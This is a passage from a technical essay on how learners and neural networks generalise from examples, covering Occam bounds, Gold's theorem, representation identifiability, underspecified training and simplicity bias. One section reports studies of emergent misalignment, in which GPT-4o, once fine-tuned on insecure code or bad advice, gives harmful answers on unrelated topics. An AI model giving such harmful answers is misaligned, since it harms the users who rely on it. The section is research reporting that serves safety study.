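of further cases from that source, where $K$ is the length of the hypothesis in bits. The proof, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives for a finite list of hypotheses, starts with one bad hypothesis. If it errs on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, it gets through $m$ random examples without a mistake with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which for the $\varepsilon$ above equals $\delta \times 2^{-K}$. The weights $2^{-K}$ of all the hypotheses add up to at most 1, so the chance that any bad hypothesis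 gets through is at most $\delta$.

With 1,000 emeralds and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit on the error rate is 2.4 per cent for the 30-bit green hypothesis and 4.1 per cent for the 55-bit grue one. Both hypotheses pass, and the guarantee is correct about both, because the examples are drawn from emeralds that people examine before 2036 and neither hypothesis errs on any of those. The guarantee would cover later emeralds only if some of the examples were later emeralds, which nobody can draw before 2036. If a tenth of the draws came from after 2036 and those stones were green, the grue hypothesis would fit all 1,000 draws less than once in $10^{45}$ attempts.

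The bound covers every fitting hypothesis at once, so it also limits how often any two of them can disagree. When green and grue disagree about an emerald, at least one of them is wrong, so they can disagree on at most 2.4 + 4.1 = 6.5 per cent of cases from the source. With 100,000 examples, this limit falls to 0.065 per cent. More data of the same kind therefore reduces how often rival concepts can disagree about cases of that kind, but it doesn't limit their disagreement about any other kind.

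The choice of language matters much less here than it did for the prior odds, which it reversed completely. A grue speaker gets 2.4 per cent for grue and 4.1 per cent for green. Aaronson sees an advantage in this kind of theorem because it requires only a decision about which hypotheses to consider, not a probability for each. But the decision has to come before the examples. Someone who waits for the data and then invents a language in which the best-fitting hypothesis takes one bit gets no guarantee.

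Neural networks usually make some mistakes on their training data. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* gives a version of the bound for that case, in which the error on new cases exceeds the error on the examples by at most $\sqrt{(K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/2m}$. For the 30-bit hypothesis and 1,000 examples, that is 10.9 percentage points. The original bound exceeds 100 per cent, and so is useless, once $K$ is more than about 1.4 times $m$. A network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits to write down, so with a million training pictures the bound would be about 1,100 per cent. A useful bound requires a much shorter description of the trained network, for example one obtained by compressing its weights.

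### Checking a label on random cases

Checking a label is simpler, because the researcher has only one hypothesis. Suppose she fixes the label "dog" and an activation cut-off, then draws 300 random pictures and finds that the label agrees with the feature on all of them. If the two disagreed on a fraction $p$ of all pictures, the chance of 300 agreements in a row would be $(1-p)^{300}$. For $p = 1$ per cent this is 4.9 per cent, so she can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on at most about 1 per cent of pictures.

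In general, the limit after $n$ cases without a disagreement is about $3/n$, because $\ln 20$ is about 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. According to *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder addressed to surgeons, the Canadian statistician Hanley set it out in 1983 for operations that had so far had no complications. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can rule out only rates above 3 per cent.

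The rule is the Occam bound with $K = 0$, so it holds only if she chose the label before seeing the 300 pictures. If she wrote a 30-bit label to fit those same pictures, the limit would be 7.9 per cent. If she prepared 20 labels and kept one that passed, the limit would be 2 per cent.

Random pictures are also a weak test of a feature that rarely activates. Suppose a feature activates on one picture in 1,000, always a dog, and a researcher wrongly labels it "cat". If cats are equally rare, the label and the feature disagree on at most two pictures in 1,000, so the wrong label passes a test of 300 random pictures at least about 55 per cent of the time. To test the label "dog", she should instead draw 300 pictures from those that activate the feature and another 300 from those that show dogs. If the label and the feature agree on all of them, she can conclude that at most about 1 per cent of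 the activations are on something else and that the feature misses at most about 1 per cent of dogs. If 50,000 pictures in her collection activate the feature, up to about 500 of them could still be wolves. These limits apply only to the collection she drew from, and networks often behave differently on pictures from elsewhere.

### What the choice of examples reveals

So far each example has counted only as a test that a hypothesis passes or fails. Examples carry more information if the learner knows that somebody drew them from the concept itself. If the concept has $|h|$ members and each is equally likely to come up, the probability of a particular sequence of $n$ examples is

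$$P(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

if they all belong to the concept, and zero otherwise. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, calls the consequence the *size principle*. Smaller concepts that fit the examples gain on larger ones, and the gain grows exponentially with the number of examples. Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, and only numbers up to 100 count.

| Concept | Members up to 100 | Probability of the four examples |
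|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 in 1,296 |
| Powers of two, with 37 in place of 32 | 6 | 1 in 1,296 |
| Powers of two, except 4 and 32 | 4 | 1 in 256 |

The examples favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 4,800 to one, because four random even numbers would rarely all be powers of two. But the examples can't separate "powers of two" from the version with 37 in place of 32, because the two concepts have the same size. They favour the version without 4 and 32 over "powers of two" by about five to one, since the size principle always gives the highest score to the concept that contains the examples and nothing else. Tenenbaum mentions this last rival as logically possible but psychologically implausible, and his model leaves such concepts out. Its 5,083 candidates are intervals and familiar mathematical sets, so the choice of candidates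 excludes rivals that the size principle can't.

With that restriction, the model predicts people well. Tenenbaum showed eight people random examples of a number concept and asked how likely 30 other numbers were to belong to it. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 0 or 1, depending on whether it was a power of two. The model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the ratings, against 74 per cent for a variant that ignored the size of the concepts. In another experiment, people saw photographs of objects with an invented name, such as "blicket". After one example they extended the name loosely to similar objects, but after three dalmatians they took it to mean dalmatians, and after three dogs of different kinds they took it to mean dogs.

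The same reasoning can favour "dog" over "dog or wolf". If a feature's extension were "dog or wolf" and a tenth of its members were wolves, a random sample of 50 members would contain only dogs about once in 194 attempts. If wolves were 1 per cent of the members, this would happen 61 per cent of the time, so 50 dogs would be very weak evidence against "dog or wolf". The calculation also assumes a random sample of the extension, but the 50 pictures are not random because they come from the top of the activation ranking.

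The size principle doesn't help with the emeralds either, because it compares the sizes of only those parts of the extensions that the sampling could have reached. For samples drawn before 2036, that part is the same for green and grue.

### Asking about the cases where rivals disagree

A researcher who can choose which cases to test can go directly to those on which rival concepts differ. If "dog" and a rival disagree on one picture in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 random pictures for a 95 per cent chance of including one on which they disagree, by the rule of three. If she knows what the rival is, she can choose such a picture and test only that one.

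A few yes/no questions can be enough to pick one concept from a list of rivals. Each answer divides the remaining rivals into two groups, and at worst the larger group survives. Nine answers have only $2^9 = 512$ possible combinations, so distinguishing 1,000 rivals takes at least 10 questions in the worst case. Ten are enough if each question splits the remaining rivals about evenly, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. But if the list consists of "dog" and 999 variants that each add one odd object, such as "dog or this mop" and "dog or that rug", each question may eliminate only one variant, and the researcher may need 999 questions.

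In the toy case with 20 yes/no questions, a learner can identify a concept from 21 well-chosen cases if she considers only concepts that, for each question, require a yes, require a no or ignore the answer. She starts with a case to which the concept applies, then changes each of its 20 answers in turn, keeping the others fixed, and checks whether the concept still applies. If it does, she concludes that the concept ignores that answer, and otherwise that it requires the original answer. Researchers do something similar when they prepare pairs of inputs that differ in one respect.

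Now suppose that the real concept is "has fur, and barks or howls", which isn't on the learner's list, and that the animal in her first case has fur, barks and howls. The concept still applies when she takes away only the bark, because the animal howls, and when she takes away only the howl, because it barks. Only the fur seems to matter, so she concludes that the concept is "has fur", which fits every answer she received. A rabbit would be a counterexample, since it has fur but neither barks nor howls, but she never asked about such an animal. Her questions quickly eliminate rivals on her list, but they leave any unlisted rival that agrees on the cases she asked about.

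A researcher can test a feature in this way, but nobody can yet check the color of emeralds in 2040. The method also doesn't help the people who train the reporter in the diamond example, because they don't know the right answers in the cases where the translator and the simulator disagree.

### Learning from positive examples alone

In 1967 Mark Gold asked what a learner could achieve with unlimited examples. In his model, a *language* is any set of strings. An adversary picks one language from a list that the learner knows and presents its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as each string eventually appears. The learner guesses a language after every string. She *identifies* the language *in the limit* if, after some finite number of strings, all of her guesses are right, even if she doesn't know that she has reached that point.

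Gold proved that for many lists no learner can always do this. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a proof that uses sequences of whole numbers in place of strings, but a simpler list shows the idea. Let the list contain "all whole numbers" and, for each $n$, "all whole numbers from $-n$ upwards". The adversary presents 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". The learner must eventually guess this, or she would fail if it were the answer. The adversary then presents $-1$ and continues upwards until she guesses "from $-1$ upwards", then presents $-2$, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so the answer is "all whole numbers", but the learner guesses wrongly infinitely often.

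The difficulty comes from having only positive examples, which never conflict with a guess that is too broad. If the adversary instead presented every number and marked each as in or out of the language, the learner could always guess the first language on the list that fits all the marks so far. Each wrong language before the right one would eventually conflict with a mark, so she would reach the right one and stay there.

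Some cognitive scientists have used Gold's theorem to argue that children must be born with knowledge specific to language, since they hear sentences but rarely learn which strings are not sentences. Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what the theorem shows. The theorem assumes an adversary who orders the examples as unhelpfully as possible, which parents don't do.

An observer who looks only at the pictures that activate a feature also sees only positive examples, and so can never find out that a label is too broad. If the feature responds only to dogs on leads and the observer labels it "dog", every activating picture will fit the label. To find the error, the observer has to look for dogs that don't activate the feature.

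Even when identification is possible, the learner may not be able to tell when she has finished. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two languages, one of all strings and one of all strings of even length. A learner who guesses "even length" until a string of odd length appears, and "all strings" after that, identifies the language in the limit. But no number of examples fixed in advance is enough, because the adversary can show that many strings of even length before showing one of odd length.

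### Producing correct cases without knowing the concept

Kleinberg and Mullainathan then changed the learner's task from naming the language to producing strings in it that the adversary hasn't shown yet. She succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, every string she produces is correct. They proved that one algorithm achieves this for every list of infinite languages, including lists for which no learner can always identify the language.

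In the example with whole numbers, any number larger than those seen so far is correct, because every language on the list includes all the whole numbers from its starting point up. The learner doesn't have to know where the language starts. Likewise, a learner who can't tell whether the language contains all strings or only those of even length can safely produce strings of even length.

Other lists require more care. If the learner produces strings from the first language on the list that fits the examples, and that language contains all of the right one plus other strings, the learner will never discover the mistake. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method works as follows.

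1. After $t$ examples, look at the first $t$ languages on the list and discard any that lacks one of the examples.
2. Call a remaining language *critical* if every remaining language before it on the list contains all of its strings.
3. Produce an unseen string from the last critical language.

If a language comes before the right one on the list and doesn't contain all of it, the adversary will eventually present a string that the language lacks, which rules it out. After finitely many steps, the only earlier languages left are those that contain the right one, so the right language is critical and stays critical. Any critical language later on the list lies entirely within the right one, so the learner's strings are correct from then on, although she never finds out which language is right. A computer may be unable to test whether one infinite set contains another, so the published algorithm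 compares longer and longer finite parts of the languages.

The later critical languages may be narrower and narrower parts of the right one, so the learner may produce correct strings from only a small part of it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this loss of breadth with image generators that produce good pictures with little variety. They left open whether the trade-off between correctness and breadth is unavoidable, a question that *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) takes up.

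Any concept people can describe has a finite description, so a single infinite list can include them all. A network might therefore produce correct new examples of a concept without having settled on its extension, just as an artist who draws only labradors always draws dogs. For the same reason, producing new cases that fit a feature's label is not enough to test the label. Suppose a program proposes the label "dog", collects 100 new pictures of dogs and finds that they all activate the feature. The result would be the same if the feature's extension were "dog or wolf".

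### When two networks must represent things alike

Another group of theorems concerns the activations inside networks and whether two networks that have learned the same task perfectly also have the same features. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if its observable behaviour determines its internal quantities. Networks are never identifiable in the strictest sense, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged.

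Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a weaker result for a large family of networks, including image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. Let $f(x)$ be the list of $M$ activations in the last layer before the output, for an input $x$. Each possible output $y$, such as a word or a category, has its own list of $M$ weights $g(y)$. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score for $y$, written $f(x) \cdot g(y)$, and it then turns the scores into probabilities:

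$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

For any two outputs $a$ and $b$, it follows that

$$\ln p(a \mid x) - \ln p(b \mid x) = \big(g(a)-g(b)\big)\cdot f(x).$$

Suppose a second network with activations $f'(x)$ gives exactly the same probabilities for every input. The left-hand side is then the same for both networks, so the right-hand side is too. With $M$ suitable pairs of outputs, this gives $M$ linear equations, and solving them shows that $f'(x) = A f(x)$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix that doesn't depend on $x$. So each unit in the second network is a fixed weighted sum of the units in the first. The pairs are suitable if their weight differences point in $M$ independent directions, which requires at least $M+1$ outputs. Roeder and colleagues call the existence of such pairs the *diversity condition*. Language models satisfy it easily, since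 they have tens of thousands of possible outputs (words and word fragments) and usually far fewer units in the layer.

The matrix $A$ can be any invertible matrix, and that leaves enough freedom to change what a unit stands for. Suppose the last layer of one network has two units, $d$ for dogs and $w$ for wolves, and the scores for "dog", "wolf" and "neither" are $d$, $w$ and 0. A second network has the units

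$$u = d + w, \qquad v = w,$$

and computes the scores as $u - v$, $v$ and 0. The outputs are identical for every picture. But the first unit stands for "dog" in one network and for "dog or wolf" in the other, and no test of the outputs could tell the two networks apart.

An observer who considers directions as well as single units will find both concepts in both networks, because $u - v$ is a direction in the second network that responds only to dogs. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this sort. Under suitable conditions, if one language model has a certain linear property, every model with the same output probabilities has it too. One such property is having a flat boundary that separates the activations for English texts from those for other texts, provided the model answers "yes" or "no" correctly when asked whether a text is in English.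 So the outputs can determine which concepts a flat boundary separates, but not which of those concepts should count as features.

Their theorem also drops the diversity condition and allows the two networks to have layers of different sizes. But its conclusion is weaker, because only the part of the activations that affects the output has to match. The rest can differ between two networks that behave identically.

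### From exact agreement to real networks

Real networks don't give exactly the same probabilities for every input, so Roeder and colleagues measured how well a linear map could turn one network's activations into another's. For small image networks, the match improved with more data and with larger networks. Among four GPT-2 models of different sizes, the last layers matched much better than earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer, but most features that researchers label are in earlier layers.

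*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs pairs of networks whose output probabilities are arbitrarily close, although no linear map relates their activations. The construction starts with a network whose activations form one cluster for each output, and rearranges the clusters so that categories that are neighbours in one network are far apart in the other. Lengthening the output weights then makes both networks almost certain of the same answer for every input, so the average difference between their probabilities shrinks towards zero while the activations do not change. The proof for exactly equal outputs does not carry over because it uses the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs, however unlikely both are. Changing an output's probability from one in a million to one in a billion changes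 that ratio by a factor of a thousand but hardly affects how well the network does in training.

The team found a similar effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. Some of these networks performed about equally well but had clearly dissimilar activations. The team then defined a stricter measure of closeness, under which networks with similar outputs must have similar activations. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure.

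Two networks can also learn representations that match each other but not the variables that produced the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes these two kinds of match. Proving the second kind requires an assumption about how the data were produced.

Further assumptions can reduce the freedom in $A$. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that certain models match within a stated tolerance, up to a rigid change such as a rotation. It then removes the rotation with *independent component analysis*, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent across the data. Only the order and signs of the directions remain free, and neither matters for a label. But the method is suited to independent quantities, and "dog" and "wolf" aren't independent in photographs that show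 one animal each, since a picture of a dog is never a picture of a wolf.

Sparse autoencoders rely on a different assumption, that only a few features are active for any one input. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that they recover the true features, and that the solution is unique, in the extreme case where almost no input contains more than one feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features per input, up to a limit, and requires at least as many data points as features. Realistic cases are less clear. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the feature activations aren't uniquely determined unless the autoencoder's directions meet certain conditions, such as overlapping very little, and little is known about whether trained autoencoders meet them.

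The example of dogs and wolves shows how sparsity can act as a tie-breaker. For 90 pictures of dogs and 10 of wolves, an autoencoder with one entry for dogs and one for wolves needs 100 activations. With the entries "dog or wolf" and "wolf", it needs 110, because each wolf activates both, so sparsity favours the separate entries. If the autoencoder has room for only one entry, "dog or wolf" covers all 100 pictures with 100 activations but reconstructs them less accurately. Without the 10 wolf pictures, each pair of entries needs 90 activations, so sparsity favours neither.

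## Experiments that train or test networks on ambiguous examples

The theorems allow two networks to fit the same examples but disagree about new cases. They don't show how often this happens or which rule a network is likely to learn. Researchers can investigate both questions by training networks on examples that fit two rules and then testing them on cases where the rules give different answers.

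### A hundred copies of one network

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text. *Fine-tuning* means training a network further on a narrower task. Here the task was to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, and the examples came from MNLI, a standard collection of such sentence pairs. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the last layer, which turns BERT's activations into one of the three answers.

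The copies performed almost identically on new MNLI pairs. Each got between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent right, and any two copies gave the same answer on 93.1 per cent of pairs on average. There were 526 pairs, out of 9,815, that all 100 copies got wrong.

The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs on which crude shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its own words. This works for "Finally she turned back to him" and "She turned to him", but "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swap subject and object, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with an average of 19. The shortcut and the grammatical rule rarely give different answers on ordinary MNLI pairs, so a copy's MNLI score hardly depends on which it has learned.

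No copy had learned the grammatical rule completely. Even the best was wrong on a third of the swapped pairs, where guessing would have been wrong on half. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers", but no copy got more than 4 per cent of such passive sentences right. So training reliably produced the shortcut on passive sentences, while on swapped pairs the outcome depended on chance.

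Some of the difference in scores between copies depends on which examples happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measures this for two sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, of which an estimated 0.21 would remain with an unlimited test set. The larger model's had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, of which an estimated 2.08 would remain, so nearly all of its variation came from differences between the copies. The 66-point range on the swapped sentences is far too wide to be explained by the choice of test examples.

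The 100 copies seem to fall into two groups. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the copies that did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences lie in one region of the space of possible weights, and the copies that failed lie in another. Gradually changing the weights of a copy in one region into those of a copy in the other would produce networks along the way that fit MNLI worse. Training moves the weights in small steps that mostly reduce the error, so a copy that has entered one region is unlikely to cross to the other.

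D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. In one of their examples of such a conflict, a network that diagnosed skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks do predict cancer in those pictures, so training favours using them, and every network trained on the pictures should end up with the same defect. When a procedure is underspecified, networks trained the same way differ because the data do not favour one rule over another.

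D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in some arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, and then ran *stress tests*, which use inputs designed to reveal how a network generalises. If all the copies do equally badly, the data probably conflict with the intended use. If some do well and others badly, the training procedure is underspecified. They found such variation in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' records. BERT shows both patterns, since all the copies failed on the passives but varied widely on the swapped sentences.

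The learning question can therefore have a different answer for each copy of a network, even when the training data are identical. A researcher who shows that one network has a feature for dogs, and not for "dog or wolf", can't assume that another network trained the same way does too.

### Whether networks prefer simple functions

When chance decides between rules that fit the data equally well, some rules can be more likely than others. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured these probabilities for a small network. The network takes seven yes/no values, passes them through two layers of 40 units each and answers yes or no. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs and so $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The researchers gave the network random weights, recorded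 which function it computed, and repeated this up to ten billion times.

If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have turned up twice. But some came up again and again. The formula that best fits the results gives the most common function a share of about 1.1 per cent. To measure complexity, the researchers wrote the network's 128 answers as a string and calculated how well a standard method could compress it. All the common functions had low complexity. This agrees with a general result about mappings of this kind, which limits the probability $P(f)$ that random weights produce a function $f$ to roughly

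$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is the estimated complexity, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the mapping but not on $f$. One reason why simple functions are common is that many weight settings compute the same one. For example, any setting in which one large constant outweighs everything else makes the network answer yes to every input.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) connected this to training in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Examples that fit two functions leave the odds between them unchanged, as emeralds seen before 2036 do for green and grue. The starting odds for the emeralds came from a choice of language, but a researcher can measure a network's starting odds by counting how often random weights produce each function. This reasoning describes a learner that picks at random among all weight settings that fit the data. Real training moves step by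 step from a single starting point, but the functions it reached in these experiments had about the complexity expected of such a learner.

Mingard and colleagues weakened networks' preference for simplicity to test whether it is what lets them generalise. They used a ten-layer network whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function, because simple functions become less dominant in it when the random starting weights vary more. They trained versions strongly and weakly biased towards simplicity to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. Picking at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit does no better than chance on those. The strongly biased network did much better than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, but both did badly on very complex targets.

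The weakly biased network still made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability of about $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probability fell only as $2^{-K/2}$, the total would grow as $2^{K/2}$, and the functions of complexity 100 would together be $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, times as likely as those of complexity 20. The strong bias also has a drawback. The function that the strongly biased network learned most often was typically simpler than the target, like the rule "always 0" that fitted the first eight binary strings.

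*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports a similar pattern for photographs and handwritten digits, where networks with a weaker bias toward simplicity made more errors on new pictures. This evidence is less direct because the researchers couldn't calculate the odds for data of this size. They also expect simplicity to be only one of many inductive biases, especially in models such as GPT-4.

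These results weaken the symmetry between green and grue, because a particular network has definite odds of learning each, and the odds can differ. But those odds depend on how the inputs are coded. A network that receives colour and time as separate numbers can compute "green" with a single unit but needs several for "grue". If it receives grue-or-bleen and time instead, the reverse is true. The compression measure has the same limitation, because it is calculated from the network's answers listed in a fixed order of the inputs.

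The odds also depend on the network's design. *Neural Redshift* (2024), an earlier paper from computer scientist Damien Teney's group, measures the complexity of networks with random weights in three ways, including how rapidly the output varies as the input changes. The preference for simple functions depended on common components such as ReLUs, which take the larger of a number and zero, residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. With ReLUs, the preference persisted at any depth and any size of weights, but the researchers could adjust or remove it by using other components.

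In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the group used a program to search for the best replacement for the ReLU on each task. On several tasks, the replacements it found favoured more complex functions and performed better than ReLUs. On image classification, they were nearly identical to ReLUs and a similar standard function. The image result partly confirms Mingard's results, since it suggests that a strong preference for simplicity suits pictures. The experiments also show that this preference comes from engineers' choices, and that different choices would change the odds between the same two rivals.

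The mathematician Thomas Fink claims a more general explanation in a talk, *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026). He has proved that, in one exactly solvable layered system, adding layers is enough to make complex outputs exponentially rare. But in Mingard's image experiments, the tanh networks with more layers favoured simple functions less.

The 100 copies of BERT diverged even though BERT has residual connections and layer normalisation. The measured preference for simplicity is very strong when the rivals differ greatly in complexity, so it can explain why networks ignore almost all the nonsensical functions that fit their data. It explains much less about which of two short, sensible rivals a network will learn, such as "dog" and "dog or wolf". None of these experiments measured the odds of learning one rather than the other for a pair like that.

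### Bad advice on one subject

Networks sometimes learn the same rule, one that nobody expected. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where misaligned behaviour goes against what people want from the model. Turner, Soligo and colleagues note in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result came out had not expected it.

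*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports later experiments that fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in several areas instead of insecure code. Some of the advice was obviously wrong (never see a doctor) and some was subtly wrong. All the advice datasets caused broad misalignment, and more of it than the insecure code did. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

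A dataset that contains only bad medical advice fits both the narrow rule "give harmful answers to medical questions" and the general rule "give harmful answers". The narrow rule changes less of the model's behaviour, which may be why the experts expected the model to learn it. The general rule is shorter because it has no clause about medicine. Like grue, the narrow rule adds a condition that makes no difference to any case in the data.

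Turner, Soligo and colleagues have investigated why models learn the general rule rather than the narrow one. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, they made the problem easier to study by restricting fine-tuning to a very small change in 9 layers of Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights. In follow-up work, they found that a model can learn the narrow rule, but they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. For a weight change of a given size, the general rule fitted the bad advice better, and its fit worsened less when they disturbed the weights at random.

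Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried a different way of reaching the narrow rule, varying the learning schedule, which sets how far the weights move at each stage of training. None of their successful runs both fitted the training data equally well and kept the model better behaved on other subjects. They also found that the model's activations on a test question *before* fine-tuning could be used to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. So the outcome depends partly on what the model learned in its original training. The general rule is short in the vocabulary of the already trained model, and which rule is shorter might differ between two models with different training histories.

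*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) confirms that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment, but finds that the effect depends heavily on minor properties of the data. A few examples of good behaviour seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this apparent cure came from a difference in the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the content, they could make the model misaligned and then aligned again repeatedly. Length seems to have been a rival concept, since "behave well" and "write answers of this length" both fitted the examples.

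*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that scores for emergent misalignment change substantially when a different judge rates the same answers, and that they don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It leaves open why narrow data generalise so broadly. The misalignment also varies across test questions, so the fine-tuned models don't simply follow the rule "give harmful answers" either.

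McCoy and colleagues suggested that stronger inductive biases could make networks more consistent. The bad-advice models appear to have such a bias, since Turner's and Soligo's groups found the same result across model families and sizes. The bias made the outcome more predictable once people knew about it, but it favoured a rule that developers did not want the model to learn.

### An explicit rule for addition

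In all these experiments the network had to work out the rule from examples. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) instead wrote the rule into the prompt and checked whether language models could keep applying it. They started from Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus and tested addition.

Their rule keeps track of the two numbers, a carry and the part of the answer written so far. At each step, the model adds the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, writes the last digit of the result in front of the answer, and removes the last digit from each number. It stops when nothing is left. For 95 + 17, the first step writes 2 and carries 1, the second writes 1 and carries 1, and the final carry gives 112. Longer numbers only take more of the same steps. The researchers asked for a record of every step as well as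 the sum, on 100 problems of each length.

Accuracy fell as the numbers grew. With the written rule, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of the sums right at 5 digits and 39 per cent at 35, while Meta's Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 per cent to zero. The rule still helped Qwen3-32B with long numbers. Without it, the model got 26 per cent right at 35 digits when asked for the sum alone, and 14 per cent when asked to work step by step in its own way. The smaller models nearly always did better without the rule.

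Most of the correct sums didn't come from the rule. The paper's main text gives 24 correct executions among Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums at 5 digits. Its appendix reports no correct executions at all, even under lenient scoring, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The appendix also reports that only 28 of the model's 594 correct sums, over all lengths, match the value implied by its final recorded step. Asked for 55900 + 40560, the model shortened both numbers properly but recorded 0 for every digit of the answer. Its record implies a sum of 100000, but its last line gave the right answer, 96460.

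It is hard to say which rule Qwen3-32B was following, because its record of the steps and its final answer seem to come from different computations. The errors in the record are too frequent to look like occasional slips. The model removed the digits correctly in over 99.9 per cent of steps, but it got the new carry right in only 49.4 per cent, about what it would achieve by always writing the same carry, and the new digit of the answer right in 14.2 per cent.

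The final answers look more like ordinary slips. Suppose a model has the same small chance of error on each digit, however long the numbers are. If it gets 90 per cent of 5-digit sums right, it should get $0.9^7$, or 48 per cent, of 35-digit sums right. Qwen3-32B got 39 per cent, which is close given that there were only 100 problems at each length. The same calculation predicts 25 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, but the model got none right, so something beyond a constant rate of slips went wrong with longer numbers.

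Barman and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models on sums with up to a fixed number of digits, then tested them on slightly longer ones. This setup is closer to Kripke's example, in which nobody has added numbers above a certain size.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Sums right within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
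| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column positions | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy collapses just past the training limit, whereas with a constant rate of slips it would still get most 16-digit sums right. This resembles quus, except that quus gives a definite answer beyond its limit. To show that the network had learned another rule, a researcher would have to find a pattern in its wrong answers that predicts new ones, but the published results record only whether each answer was exactly right. The researchers also point out that longer numbers test two abilities at once, because a network may know how to add but fail to represent a 16-digit number properly.

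In the last row of the table, Qwen3-0.6B also received information about which column each digit belongs to. This information doesn't tell the network how to carry, and the range of training sums was the same, but it got 34 per cent of the longest sums right instead of none. Barman and colleagues count the column information as an inductive bias that affects how the network extends its finite examples. They take the remaining failures as evidence that the network still hasn't acquired the rule.

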